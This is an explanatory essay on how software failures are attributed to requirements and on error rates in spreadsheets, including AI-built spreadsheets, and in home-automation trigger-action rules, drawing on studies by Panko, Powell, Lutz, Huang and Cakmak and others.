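Bell and Thayer's *Software Requirements* (1976) presented data from TRW, an American defence company. Two reviews of a 2,500-page specification for a missile defence system had found 972 problems in about 8,250 paragraphs, and some could have made the whole system fail. Bell and Thayer also reported that in large systems, at most about 12% of the errors found in the code came from requirements and stayed hidden until testing. Both findings can be true because a problem that reviewers correct on paper never reaches the code, so a project can have hundreds of bad requirements and trace few of its bugs to them.

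The lowest figure is 4.9%, from AT&T. In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) surveyed the developers who had dealt with problem reports during the testing of one release. Faults that began in the requirements accounted for 4.9% of the reports, compared with 28.8% for design and coding. About two-thirds of the questionnaires came back, some developers were recalling work from nine months earlier, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

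### One problem, several possible categories

Johnson and Holloway attribute the gap between Vinter's 24% and Beizer's 8% to Vinter's use of nine broad categories and Beizer's use of several dozen narrower ones. They doubt that US government projects were three times better at requirements than the companies Vinter studied.

The number of categories can't fully explain the gap, because splitting "requirements" into ten narrower headings leaves the total unchanged. The share changes only when reports are assigned to a different category, such as "functionality", which contains a further 25% of Vinter's reports. Johnson and Holloway did not reclassify either set of reports, so it is unclear from their paper how much of the gap is due to the categories and how much to real differences between the projects.

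The AT&T figure also depends on where the boundaries lie. The total includes duplicate reports and faults in the test equipment. It also includes a "no problem" group, 15.9% of the reports, in which the software was right and somebody had misunderstood it. Lutz and Mikulski counted similar false alarms in the rover tests as discoveries about requirements. Simple arithmetic on the published percentages shows how much such choices matter:

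| Data | Rule for counting | Requirements share |
|---|---|---|
| Vinter's bug reports | As published | 24% |
| | Exclude requirements that changed | 18% |
| | Include everything under "functionality" | 49% |
| AT&T problem reports | As published | 4.9% |
| | Divide only by faults from requirements, design and coding | 15% |
| | Divide by all reports, but include misunderstandings | 21% |

The 49% is an upper limit, since some functionality bugs were surely plain coding errors.

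Even people classifying the same reports can disagree. Bell and Thayer describe a graduate class at UCLA in which one team of students specified a system for matching students with jobs and another team designed it. The designers filed and classified 20 reports about problems in the specification, and Bell and Thayer then classified the same reports. Bell and Thayer found three cases of requirements that contradicted each other. The designers had recorded none, because they classified contradictions as ambiguities.

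Experts had a similar dispute over the failed first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its guidance software, reused from the Ariane 4, failed while converting a number into a format too small to hold it, and both guidance units shut down. Engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected, for reasons that applied to the Ariane 4's flight path but not to the Ariane 5's.

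The official inquiry blamed errors of specification and design. Jézéquel and Meyer, two software researchers, called the failure a reuse error. In a 1998 reply to them and others, the computer scientist Ladkin classified it as a requirements error, because nobody had carried the limit on that number over into the Ariane 5 requirements. They all agreed on what the software did, but a table of causes could list the explosion under any of these three categories.

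### How hindsight produces missing requirements

Hindsight can bias these judgements towards blaming requirements. Johnson and Holloway describe a common argument that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so they must have failed to capture a requirement. People can apply this argument to any failure, even the coding mistake that made a $50 shirt sell for $10, because they can always say afterwards that the specification should have ruled out such a price.

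NASA training slides (2022) show the same difficulty. They list missing requirements under coding and logic errors, with the comment that "many errors can be discussed as 'missing' requirements".

Johnson and Holloway's main example is a Boeing 717 that took off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. About three and a half minutes after the engines went to full power, fuel stopped flowing to the right engine. The crew had no warning but landed safely using the left one.

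An electronic controller had cut the power to a fuel valve, and a spring had closed the valve. The controller has two channels so that one can take over if the other fails, but both had shut down. In the first channel, engineers had filled the unused part of a memory chip with binary 1s. Some of these had turned into 0s, which made the channel fail a check for corrupted data. In the second channel, the solder had cracked at five resistors, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as they heated up. Both channels used the same kind of resistor pack, so they shared this weakness. Intermittent faults did not always trigger a maintenance warning, which made the deterioration harder to notice.

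An analyst could classify the memory setting as a requirements error, because the engineers made a wrong assumption about the conditions in which the software would run. It could also be a design error, since engineers might reasonably leave such a setting to detailed design, or a testing error, if an earlier requirement was that the controller must withstand changed bits and nobody checked that it did.

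None of these labels covers the cracked solder, and the engine would have kept running if the second channel had kept working. Three weeks later, the same aircraft's left engine lost power. Inspectors found cracked solder joints in both channels of its controller, so a different memory setting might not have prevented that loss of power.

The manufacturer changed the unused memory from 1s to 0s, revised the maintenance warnings and issued instructions for reducing stress on the resistors. The airline began checking for fault codes between flights. No recommendation dealt with how engineers develop requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that the investigators may have missed a chance to prevent similar errors in future products, or may have thought perfect requirements impossible and concentrated on making existing aircraft safe.

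The case shows a problem with any count that gives each incident one primary cause, as HSE's does. Ladkin points out that accidents usually have many causes, each necessary for the accident to happen. If analysts recorded every cause, the Boeing incident could count under requirements, hardware and maintenance, and the percentages for a set of accidents could total far more than 100%.

Johnson and Holloway's example shows how a focus on requirements can hide an accident's other causes. They say the example is typical of a much larger class of accidents, but they analyse only this one in detail, so it can't show how often that happens.

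### NASA's catalogue of missing code

A newer NASA count, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. Most involved spacecraft, rockets or aircraft, but a few were well-known medical and commercial failures. Prokop and her colleagues asked whether adding some code could have averted each problem, rather than what its root cause was. They answered yes for 22 of the 55, or 40%.

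According to a NASA technical bulletin (2023), this category includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and an inability to handle unanticipated situations, so the 40% is not a count of missing requirements alone. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether a requirement should have told the developers to consider the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. She thinks requirements in practice contain far too little detail to prevent many of these incidents.

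The analysts also judged that in nine of the 22 cases, the project could not reasonably have known about the problem in advance. In the other 13, or 24% of the catalogue, code was missing and someone might reasonably have foreseen the need for it. These judgements are open to dispute. The nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the software responded to faulty sensor data, and some engineers would say that a specification should cover faulty sensors.

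Only ten of the 55 incidents (18%) were programming mistakes in the traditional sense. In 24 of the other 45, the analysts found neither missing code nor a traditional programming mistake. Some of these came from a bad command sent by an operator and others from a wrong value in a data file, so the remaining 82% cannot all be attributed to requirements. The analysts counted Ariane 5 among the ten programming mistakes, which is yet another classification of that failure.

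Prokop acknowledges that the teams used hindsight to choose incidents for the catalogue. They included an incident if someone could possibly have written the software differently.

### The origin of "over 90%"

Some writers give a far higher figure than any of these counts. In his 1998 article on Ariane 5, Ladkin remarked in parentheses that over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". He also named Knight and Leveson as a source, but qualified that attribution with "I believe".

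Ladkin does not identify the JPL study. Lutz's 1993 paper on Voyager and Galileo is the obvious candidate, but it found missing requirements in nearly half of one subset of the safety-related errors. It also covered errors that engineers caught during testing, so it could not provide a percentage of failures in use.

The second source is no clearer. Knight and Leveson worked with Brilliant on an experiment in which programmers wrote several programs from the same specification. According to Prokop, more than one program failed at the same time much more often than expected by chance. Ladkin may have meant this work, but it measured whether programs fail independently, not where failures begin.

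Johnson and Holloway quote Ladkin's remark with its qualifications. Later in their paper, they give the claim that 90% of all accidents are due to requirements failures as an example of a sweeping generalisation.

### The best case for blaming requirements

A defender of Leveson's claim could reply that it concerns accidents, while most of the low figures come from bug reports. Testers who work from the specification are likely to miss the errors in it. Suppose a program has 80 coding errors and 20 requirement errors. If testing removes 70 of the coding errors and none of the requirement errors, requirement errors go from 20% of all the errors to 67% of those that remain.

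Some of the evidence fits this argument. HSE's 44% comes from incidents, and the figures of 5% to 24% come from bug reports or testing. These studies covered different systems and used different categories, so the comparison is weak. Lutz found stronger support on Voyager and Galileo, where safety-related errors began in the requirements more often than other errors did.

Records may also miss requirement problems. Bell and Thayer warn that people often fail to notice them or blame them on bad design or the limits of the technology. In the UCLA class, the written reports documented 32 problems, but the instructor, Barry Boehm, estimated there were more than 50. This bias is the opposite of the one Johnson and Holloway describe, and no study here measures which is larger.

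The flight records support the argument less. If testing removes mainly coding errors, most of the problems that remain in flight should come from requirements. But among the critical flight reports that Lutz and Mikulski examined, more led to a change in the flight code alone than to a new requirement for the flight software. NASA's review of root causes doesn't settle the question, because it counted requirements and design together.

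In the counts that separate requirements from design, requirements account for at most half of the errors or incidents. Requirement problems still appear in every dataset, and they probably make up a larger share of serious failures than of ordinary bugs. A more reliable estimate would need several analysts to classify the same incidents independently and record every contributing cause.

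## Error rates in spreadsheets

The engineers at JPL and Bosch wrote requirements for other people to build from. Someone who makes a spreadsheet both decides what it should do and builds it, usually without training in either. Researchers call this end-user programming, which means making software for one's own use rather than as a profession.

Suppose the shop owner keeps prices in a spreadsheet. A shirt's price is in cell B2, and the owner types =B2*0.8 into C2, under the heading "Member price". This formula is both the requirement for what members should pay and the program that calculates it. No developer reads it and asks about jackets already on sale. If the owner types 0.75 by mistake, both the requirement and the program are wrong, so the distinction between a requirement defect and a programming error largely disappears. What the owner actually wants is still separate from the formula,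 but the heading may be the spreadsheet's only other record of it.

Spreadsheets also make errors easier to measure, because researchers can give people a small problem with a known solution and calculate the cell error rate, which is the share of cells that contain an error.

### Bidding for a wall

In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) gave 72 business students a deliberately easy problem to find out whether earlier experiments had found so many errors only because their problems were hard or required knowledge of accounting.

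The students had to calculate a builder's bid for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, in either lava rock at $3 per cubic foot or brick at $2. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. The students had to add 20% to wages for fringe benefits, then 30% to the total cost for profit.

For the brick wall, two people working 24 hours each together earn $480, or $576 with benefits. The 240 cubic feet of brick cost another $480, which brings the total to $1,056. Adding 30% gives a bid of $1,373.

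Of the 72 spreadsheets, 27 (38%) contained an error. The students made 30 errors in total. The model solution has 25 cells, so the cell error rate was 30 out of 1,800, or 1.7%. In eleven cases the student forgot that the crew had two people. That mistake halves the labour cost and lowers the brick bid to $998, which looks plausible but is less than the job would cost the builder.

Most students found the problem easy. Those who made errors rated it no harder than those who didn't.

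### The average over 14 experiments

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2015) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for various tasks. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. Panko also cites four large sets of software inspections in industry, which found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. Cells and lines of code are different units, but the similar rates suggest that lack of training is not the main reason for spreadsheet errors.

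Error rates vary widely around the average. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists earlier experiments with cell error rates from about 1% to 21%, but the researchers did not all measure the same thing. Three studies counted only cells with formulas, and two of these counted errors before participants could correct them. Two others counted only the cells that link one sheet to another.

Most participants were students, and researchers have used the same few problems repeatedly. Panko criticises both practices in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* and calls the wall problem "especially problematic" because people make so few errors on it. The 3.9% figure is therefore a rough guide to first drafts, and different tasks could have produced 2% or 6%.

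### Logic, mechanical and omission errors

Mechanical errors in a spreadsheet include mistyping a number and pointing to the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong formula, such as one that adds a builder's 30% profit to the cost of the labour but not the bricks.

Panko reports the split between these two types and omissions for two experiments, one that he ran with Halverson and one with Sprague, which used the wall problem:

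| Experiment | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Halverson | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| With Sprague (wall problem) | 44% | 3% | 53% |

The 53% figure is probably not typical. Panko calls it an anomaly caused by the task's wording. Two short sentences gave the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day, and almost every omission was one of these numbers. Students had to hold all three in mind while writing a formula. They might have omitted far fewer if the task had presented them in a list.

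These omissions also differ from the ones in the spacecraft studies. The wall problem stated the size of the crew and the students left it out of their formulas, whereas at JPL nobody had written down the missing requirement. A builder bidding for a real wall also has to think of mortar, which the problem never mentions. Panko points out that avoiding omissions outside the laboratory means considering every relevant factor, which people are not good at. Experiments with complete written instructions can't measure how often people fail to do this, so they probably understate how often people leave things out.

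Experienced users make omissions too. Panko describes a 1987 study by Brown and Gould in which nine experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. The share of spreadsheets with errors was 44% excluding omissions and 63% including them.

### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

Errors in even 1% or 4% of cells can be a serious problem, because a spreadsheet's final result usually depends on a chain of cells, and one wrong cell is enough to make it wrong.

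A result is right only if all *n* cells that lead to it are right. If each cell has a probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, all *n* are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Linked cells | 1% of cells wrong | 3.9% of cells wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% |

People find it hard to estimate a spreadsheet's chance of containing an error from the error rate of its formulas. According to *Thinking is Bad*, many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. Panko erred in the other direction in 1996, giving the correct formula but then writing that, with an error rate of 1%, a chain of only ten or twenty cells would be very close to certain to contain an error. The formula gives 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty.

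Independence means that an error in one cell doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The calculation also assumes that every cell is equally error-prone. Neither assumption is strictly true for the wall problem, where over a third of the errors concerned the size of the crew, but the formula still works fairly well there. With 25 cells and an error rate of 1.7%, it predicts that about 35% of spreadsheets will contain an error, and the actual figure was 38%.

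People copy formulas in business spreadsheets, so it makes more sense to count only the ones written separately. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, examined 50 working spreadsheets and found a median of 1,294 formulas. Only 105 or 193 of these were unique, depending on which program counted them. At the error rates in the table, even 105 formulas are likely to include an error.

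### Audits of working spreadsheets

Panko also compiles close inspections of 85 spreadsheets from outside the laboratory, mostly by commercial auditing firms. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets.

The audits used different definitions of an error, however. Coopers & Lybrand, an accounting firm, counted spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, Panko notes, while its competitor KPMG counted "major errors". In a 1992 audit not included in the 85, British tax inspectors counted only errors large enough to require an extra tax payment, and found them in just 11% of 273 spreadsheets.

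Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, object that 30 of the audited spreadsheets were early versions of financial models, which their developers later revised an average of six times. The auditors had raised "issues" about them, and an issue in a draft may not be an error in the finished product. Leaving out these 30 barely changes the main result, since 50 of the other 55 spreadsheets (91%) had errors, but it lowers an earlier average cell error rate by Panko from 5.2% to 1.3%.

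*Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) reports an audit of 50 spreadsheets in use at companies, a college, a state agency and elsewhere. The spreadsheets contained 270,722 formulas in total. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training.

| | Including poor practice | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
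| Spreadsheets with at least one error | 94% | 86% |
| Separate errors | 483 | 281 |
| Share of formula cells affected | 1.79% | 0.87% |

Most of the poor practice was typing a number into a formula instead of referring to a cell that contains it. If the shop owner types 0.8 into 300 formulas, every price is right until the discount changes. After that, any formula the owner forgets to update gives the wrong price.

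Error rates varied widely. By the wider definition, 46% of the spreadsheets had errors in fewer than 2% of their formulas, but one had errors in 28%. When error rates vary, the compounding calculation overstates the share of spreadsheets that contain an error. Suppose half of all 100-cell spreadsheets have no errors, and each cell in the other half has a 2% chance of an error. The average is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance that a spreadsheet contains an error. Only 43% of the spreadsheets would contain one, because all the errors are in one half.

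Only seven of the 281 wrong results (2.5%) were omissions, compared with 31% and 53% of the errors in the two experiments. The audit could detect only some kinds of omission, so the low figure doesn't show that people at work rarely leave things out. The auditors recorded an omission only where a formula depended on a blank cell. They had no contact with the people who built the spreadsheets, so they couldn't know if somebody had forgotten delivery costs, for example. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not uncover errors in formulating the underlying problem.

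Audits also miss many mistakes that people make while using a finished spreadsheet, such as sorting it incorrectly. In a user study, *Kale* (2026) compared Google Sheets with an experimental spreadsheet program designed to prevent such errors. Four of the five risks in the study caused errors in Google Sheets, at rates of 30% to 83%. The paper calls these rates "orders of magnitude" above Panko's 3.9%, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers built their tasks around known traps, whereas Panko's average includes every routine cell.

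### How serious the errors are

Even if nearly every spreadsheet contains an error, many may still be useful. Powell and colleagues found almost no research on the consequences of errors. In one detailed audit, the errors had changed the results by 1.2%, and in another, one of two spreadsheets was off by 16%. Consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko that about 5% had serious errors.

Powell and colleagues mention a school that lost £30,000 after underestimating its budget, because somebody had entered numbers as text. In another case, some police applicants were told they had passed a test they had failed, because somebody had sorted the spreadsheet incorrectly. Such cases show that spreadsheet errors can do harm, but not how often they do, since small errors that make no difference rarely get reported.

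### Whether laboratory rates apply at work

Powell and colleagues warn against using laboratory error rates to estimate those in business. In an experiment, one person builds a small spreadsheet in a short time and rarely uses it again. An important business spreadsheet is typically large, and a team may develop it over a long period and use it repeatedly, which gives its users more chances to notice errors.

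Panko makes the opposite complaint about the audits, which can count only the errors auditors find. Powell and colleagues' auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet. Inspections that each took about a week found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. Powell and colleagues agree that their own figures are almost certainly too low.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree more about the error rate than about its consequences. If the auditors found 60% of the wrong results, which is about what people manage in experiments, the true rate would be close to 1.5% rather than 0.87%, but still well below 3.9%. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 100 separately written formulas would have a 78% chance of containing an error, if the errors were independent.

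### How many errors people find when they check

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. They get more than 95% of cells right when they build a spreadsheet, but Panko reports that they found only 60% of the errors on average in nine checking experiments with over 1,000 participants.

Some spreadsheet errors are much harder to detect than others. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and nobody found all 14.

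*Thinking is Bad* gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips in typing or pointing, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for omissions and other faults in the overall model. "About zero" is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, since some people do notice missing items. But the order makes sense, because someone who checks a spreadsheet cell by cell will come across every wrong formula, even if they don't recognise it as wrong, while an omitted item has no cell to check.

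Checking one's own work may be harder still. After the wall experiment, Panko spent 20 minutes teaching the students to find errors, then returned their spreadsheets. Only three of the 19 students whose spreadsheets were wrong corrected them, and most changed nothing. He had expected a poor result, partly because the thinking that causes an error may also hide it later, and partly because the students' spreadsheets were badly laid out.

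Seeing a spreadsheet's formulas does not necessarily help people find its errors. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Galletta and others in which some people could see the formulas and others saw only the resulting numbers. Both groups found about half of the errors. This is surprising, because some errors are obvious in a formula and almost invisible in a result. The people who saw the formulas may not have known how to use them.

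People also don't reliably find a spreadsheet's errors by using it. In a study by Teo and Tan, also covered in the review by Powell and colleagues, participants built a spreadsheet and then changed some of the numbers to see what would happen. While doing this, they corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic and omission errors, but they also made new ones.

Software can do part of the checking. Powell and colleagues used a program that tested each formula for 25 warning signs, such as a reference to a blank cell. It missed 64% of the cells that the auditors eventually judged to be wrong, and 90% of its warnings were false alarms. The program's map of each sheet was more useful. It showed which formulas were copies of one another, so a cell that broke the pattern stood out. The auditors found 44% of the errors this way. Such a map does not reveal a mistake that every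 row repeats, such as applying the wrong discount.

### Overconfidence

The evidence suggests that most people who miss 40% of errors don't know it, so they may not take the care they otherwise could. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, had students build a two-year income statement for a company that sells slow cookers, then asked how likely they were to have made an error. Those who had worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they had done the task correctly, well over half raised their hands.

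In a second experiment, he tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, one for the wall problem and one for a harder version of the income statement. Before they began, 28 of them read that 40% of earlier students had made errors on the wall problem and 80% on the income statement. Seven of those 28 (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27 (7%). With so few students, chance may explain much of the difference.

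The students also grew more confident as they worked. Averaged over both groups, their estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they started to 38% afterwards. Panko suggests that people conclude they are good at catching errors because they notice the ones they correct but not the ones they miss.

The students' estimates also contradicted one another. On average, they put the chance of an error in any single cell at 12.5%. At that rate, a 25-cell wall spreadsheet would contain an error about 96% of the time. Before starting the wall problem, however, the two groups had put the chance of an error in their whole spreadsheet at only 34% and 53%. People may be overconfident partly because they don't realise how quickly small risks add up.

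Regular feedback might correct this. Research that Panko cites found that expert bridge players judge their chances accurately, because they see and analyse the result of every hand. Blackjack dealers, who have no reason to analyse the hands they deal, judge no better than other people. Most spreadsheet authors are like the dealers, because few test their work and so they seldom learn which cells were wrong.

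### What experience changes

Panko and Sprague gave the wall problem to three groups with different amounts of experience. Panko lists the results:

| Group | People | Spreadsheets with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 102 | 35% | 2.2% |
| MBA students with little or no experience | 26 | 35% | 2.1% |
| MBA students with at least 250 hours' experience | 17 | 24% | 1.1% |

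The experienced group's cell error rate was half that of the others. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment had only 17 people and could easily have missed a real difference of this size, so Panko went too far when he later described the error rates as "almost identical". Elsewhere, he cites research on other kinds of work in which novices commonly make about twice as many errors as experienced people.

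Halving the error rate per cell helps, but it lowers the chance that a spreadsheet contains an error by less than half, because the risk compounds across cells. With 100 independent cells, going from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of at least one error from 87% to 63%.

When people check spreadsheets, knowing the subject may matter more than knowing the software. In their review, Powell and colleagues describe another experiment by Galletta and others, in which people with accounting expertise found more errors, while people with spreadsheet expertise only found them faster. But Powell and colleagues also cite Purser and Chadwick, who found that experienced users detected a much higher percentage of errors than novices.

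### Working and checking in groups

Groups make fewer errors than individuals, at least when they are large enough. In the slow-cooker experiment, Panko had another 45 students work in threes, with one computer per group. Only 27% of their spreadsheets contained an error, compared with 86% for students working alone. With only 15 groups, the true benefit could be considerably smaller or larger. The effect was weaker in an earlier experiment in Panko's list, where 79% of individuals, 78% of pairs and 64% of groups of four produced a spreadsheet with an error. The cell error rate fell more steeply, from 5.6% for individuals to 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four.

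Groups also do better at checking. In a 1999 experiment, Panko found that individuals caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups of three caught 83%. The gains were largest for the errors that were hardest to find.

If three people each had an independent 63% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 95% of errors. The groups caught fewer, presumably because some errors are hard for everyone, so members tend to miss the same ones. According to Powell and colleagues, the groups mostly pooled what their members had already found separately. The benefit therefore seems to come more from having more people look than from the discussion afterwards.

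Panko recommends adapting software companies' inspections to spreadsheets. Before looking for errors, the team meets to go through the program line by line and learn what each part is for. Members then work separately, for no more than about an hour at a time and at about 100 lines an hour, because people miss more when they are tired or rushed. The meeting is especially important for catching omissions. An inspector who knows that a spreadsheet should cover every cost of building a wall might ask about mortar, while one who sees only the formulas has little reason to.

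Panko estimates that such checking would take 20% to 40% of the effort of developing a spreadsheet. When researchers asked spreadsheet developers whether they spent that much time on testing, the developers typically answered that doing so would be crazy.

### Spreadsheets made with AI

AI models can now write a spreadsheet's formulas from a user's description of what it should do, so specifying a spreadsheet and building it are separate jobs again. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a version of the wall problem with prices in pounds and Welsh granite instead of lava rock. Sixteen (80%) produced the correct bids, compared with 62% of students in the 1996 experiment, though the students' version had different numbers.

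Of the four models that failed, two gave exactly the same wrong bids for both materials, and the other two agreed with each other on the brick wall. Someone who compared answers from two models could therefore have found that they matched and still had the wrong price. Groups of people have a similar weakness when all their members miss the same error.

Thorne reports that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers on more complex tasks. The models were from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current ones would do.

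A spreadsheet can show correct answers and still be badly built. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) tested Excel AI, an add-on to ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. It produced good spreadsheets for seven of eight short problems. The eighth problem was to calculate the cost of buying apples every day for a month, without any prices or quantities. The tool made up plausible figures and listed the correct daily costs, but as plain numbers instead of formulas. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed that these costs would stay the same if the user typed in the real prices.

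Grossman and colleagues got a different spreadsheet when they repeated a request. On the wall problem, the results were sometimes excellent and sometimes poor. A person who has checked one AI-made spreadsheet therefore can't assume that another from the same request will be as good.

Larger tasks are harder for AI models. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) tested them on business work that included building financial models, finding errors and making charts. The three best closed models (those not released for download) scored between 24% and 35%. On 30 of the more difficult examples, four spreadsheet products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, did no better than the kind of model they are built on did alone. Newer models may well score higher.

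These scores can't be compared with Panko's 3.9%, because they are for whole tasks and his figure is for cells. If a task counts as correct only when everything in it is right, errors compound for AI models as they do for people. A model that got 99% of cells right would complete a 100-cell task without an error only 37% of the time, assuming errors are independent.

An AI model that always includes the second crew member would eliminate the most common error in the 1996 experiment. The wall problem can't show whether a model or a student would also include costs the builder never mentioned, such as mortar, because the correct solution contains only the costs that Panko wrote into the task.

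## Home automation rules written by ordinary users

Untrained people write home automation rules for themselves, as they do spreadsheets. With a home automation service, anyone can fill in a short form on a phone to make a lamp come on at sunset. Most of these services use trigger-action rules, which have the form "if this happens, do that". The best-known service, IFTTT, is named after "if this then that". Such a rule is both the requirement and the program, like a spreadsheet formula, but it also has to take effect at the right moment, and everyday language is often vague about when that is.

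A trigger can be an event or a state. An event happens at a single moment, such as when rain starts. A state, such as "it is raining", lasts for a while and is either true or false at any given time. Many faulty rules come from confusing the two.

### One rule, five behaviours

Suppose somebody writes, "If it is raining and I am out, close the window." Both triggers are states, so the sentence leaves open the moment at which the window should close. A developer could build at least five different programs from it:

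| When the rule acts | You leave at 9, rain starts at 10 | Rain starts at 9, you leave at 10 | Later, in the rain, a housemate opens the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, as soon as both are true | Closes at 10 | Closes at 10 | Stays open |
| Continuously, while both are true | Closes at 10 | Closes at 10 | Closes again |
| When rain starts, if you are out | Closes at 10 | Stays open | Stays open |
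| When you leave, if it is raining | Stays open | Closes at 10 | Stays open |
| When rain starts at the moment you leave | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open |

If you leave before the rain starts, the first three programs close the window at the same time, so testing the rule that day would not reveal which one you had. The sentence also leaves out whether the window should open again when the rain stops. Some people would assume it should, and others would be annoyed to find it open.

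### How people read rules

*Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (Ur, McManus and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 226 people in which inexperienced users quickly learned to write rules with several triggers or actions. The participants got about 80% of the rules right, according to *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015). That is a good result for beginners, but if each rule has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, a home with ten rules has only an 11% chance of having all of them right.

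Huang and Cakmak objected that earlier tests had not examined whether people knew exactly how their rules would behave. They showed 60 people rules and asked when each one would act. About half had never programmed, and only one had used IFTTT.

| Trigger | Most common answer | People (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| It turns 10:00 am (event) | At exactly that moment | 53 |
| The doorbell rings (event) | At exactly that moment | 38 |
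| It is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm (state) | Any time during the hour | 46 |
| It is raining (state) | Within a minute | 19 |
| It is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm (two states) | Any time while both are true | 23 |
| It turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings (two events) | Only if both happen at exactly the same time | 33 |

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Eighteen people thought the rain rule would act as soon as the rain began, and few homeowners would mind if it took a minute longer. But a coffee machine that starts at 3:55 is a problem for someone who expects coffee at 3:00. People agreed most when a rule combined one event with one state. On average, 85% said such a rule would act when the event happened, provided the state was true.

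They also disagreed about how long an action would last. When an event triggered the rule, they answered 56% of the time that the lights would never turn off by themselves. When the trigger was a state, as in "if it is raining, turn the lights on", they gave that answer only 33% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly expected the system to turn the lights off again, which would require a second rule in a service like IFTTT.

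### How people write them

Huang and Cakmak then asked 42 other people to write rules for situations described in ordinary language. One task was to write a rule that emails you on days when you arrive at work on time, given that work starts at 9:00 am. Twelve people (29%) wrote a correct rule. Half of the group wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which requires two events to happen at the same moment, so someone who arrives at 8:50 gets no email.

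In another task, participants had to set the thermostat to 72 °F when the temperature outside was below 40 °F and keep it off otherwise. Most wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six of the 42 also wrote one to turn it off. Both requirements were in the instructions, so this omission resembles the forgotten second crew member in Panko's wall problem.

Huang and Cakmak suggest that people left out the second rule because they thought the heating would turn itself off. That probably explains only some of the cases, because when asked later about a similar rule, 64% of the same people said the thermostat would stay on. Many participants therefore seem to have known that such a rule doesn't undo itself, but still didn't write a second rule to turn the heating off.

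Participants did not come up with the tasks themselves, and small differences in wording may have affected the results. In a third task, people had to set up an email alert if anyone was in the house "while everyone's at work (9:00 am - 5:00 pm every day)". Eight people left the hours out of their rule. Home alarms often rely on the owner to switch them off, so they may have assumed this one would too.

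Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bug, which involve timing, the order in which rules run, or wrong expectations about what the system will do. They asked 153 people to predict the behaviour of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. For most classes, people predicted the behaviour less accurately when the bug was present. This matters because someone who mispredicts what a faulty rule will do has no reason to change it.

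Two sensible rules can also cause a problem when combined. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) give the example of Bob, who has one rule that locks his door at 7 pm and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. If he comes home at 8 pm, the door unlocks and stays unlocked. Bob may expect it to lock again because it is after 7 pm, but the first rule runs only when the clock reaches 7 pm.

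### Whether better wording helps

If people confuse events with states, more precise words might prevent some of the errors. *If when is better than if (and while might help)* (Gallitto, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2020) found some support for this in a pilot study with non-programmers. A larger experiment suggests that one of the words in the title is a poor choice.

*Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (Andrao, 2025) reports a study that recruited 85 Italian speakers with no training in programming, 81 of whom remained in the results after exclusions and lost data. Participants read short scenarios, each with a rule, such as "when it rains, close the window immediately" for keeping water out of the house. For each rule, they decided whether the trigger was momentary or lasting.

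| Word introducing the trigger | Events classified correctly | States classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as | 93.8% | – |
| When | 42.8% | – |
| While | – | 95.1% |
| As long as | – | 92.8% |
| If | 64.0% | 50.0% |

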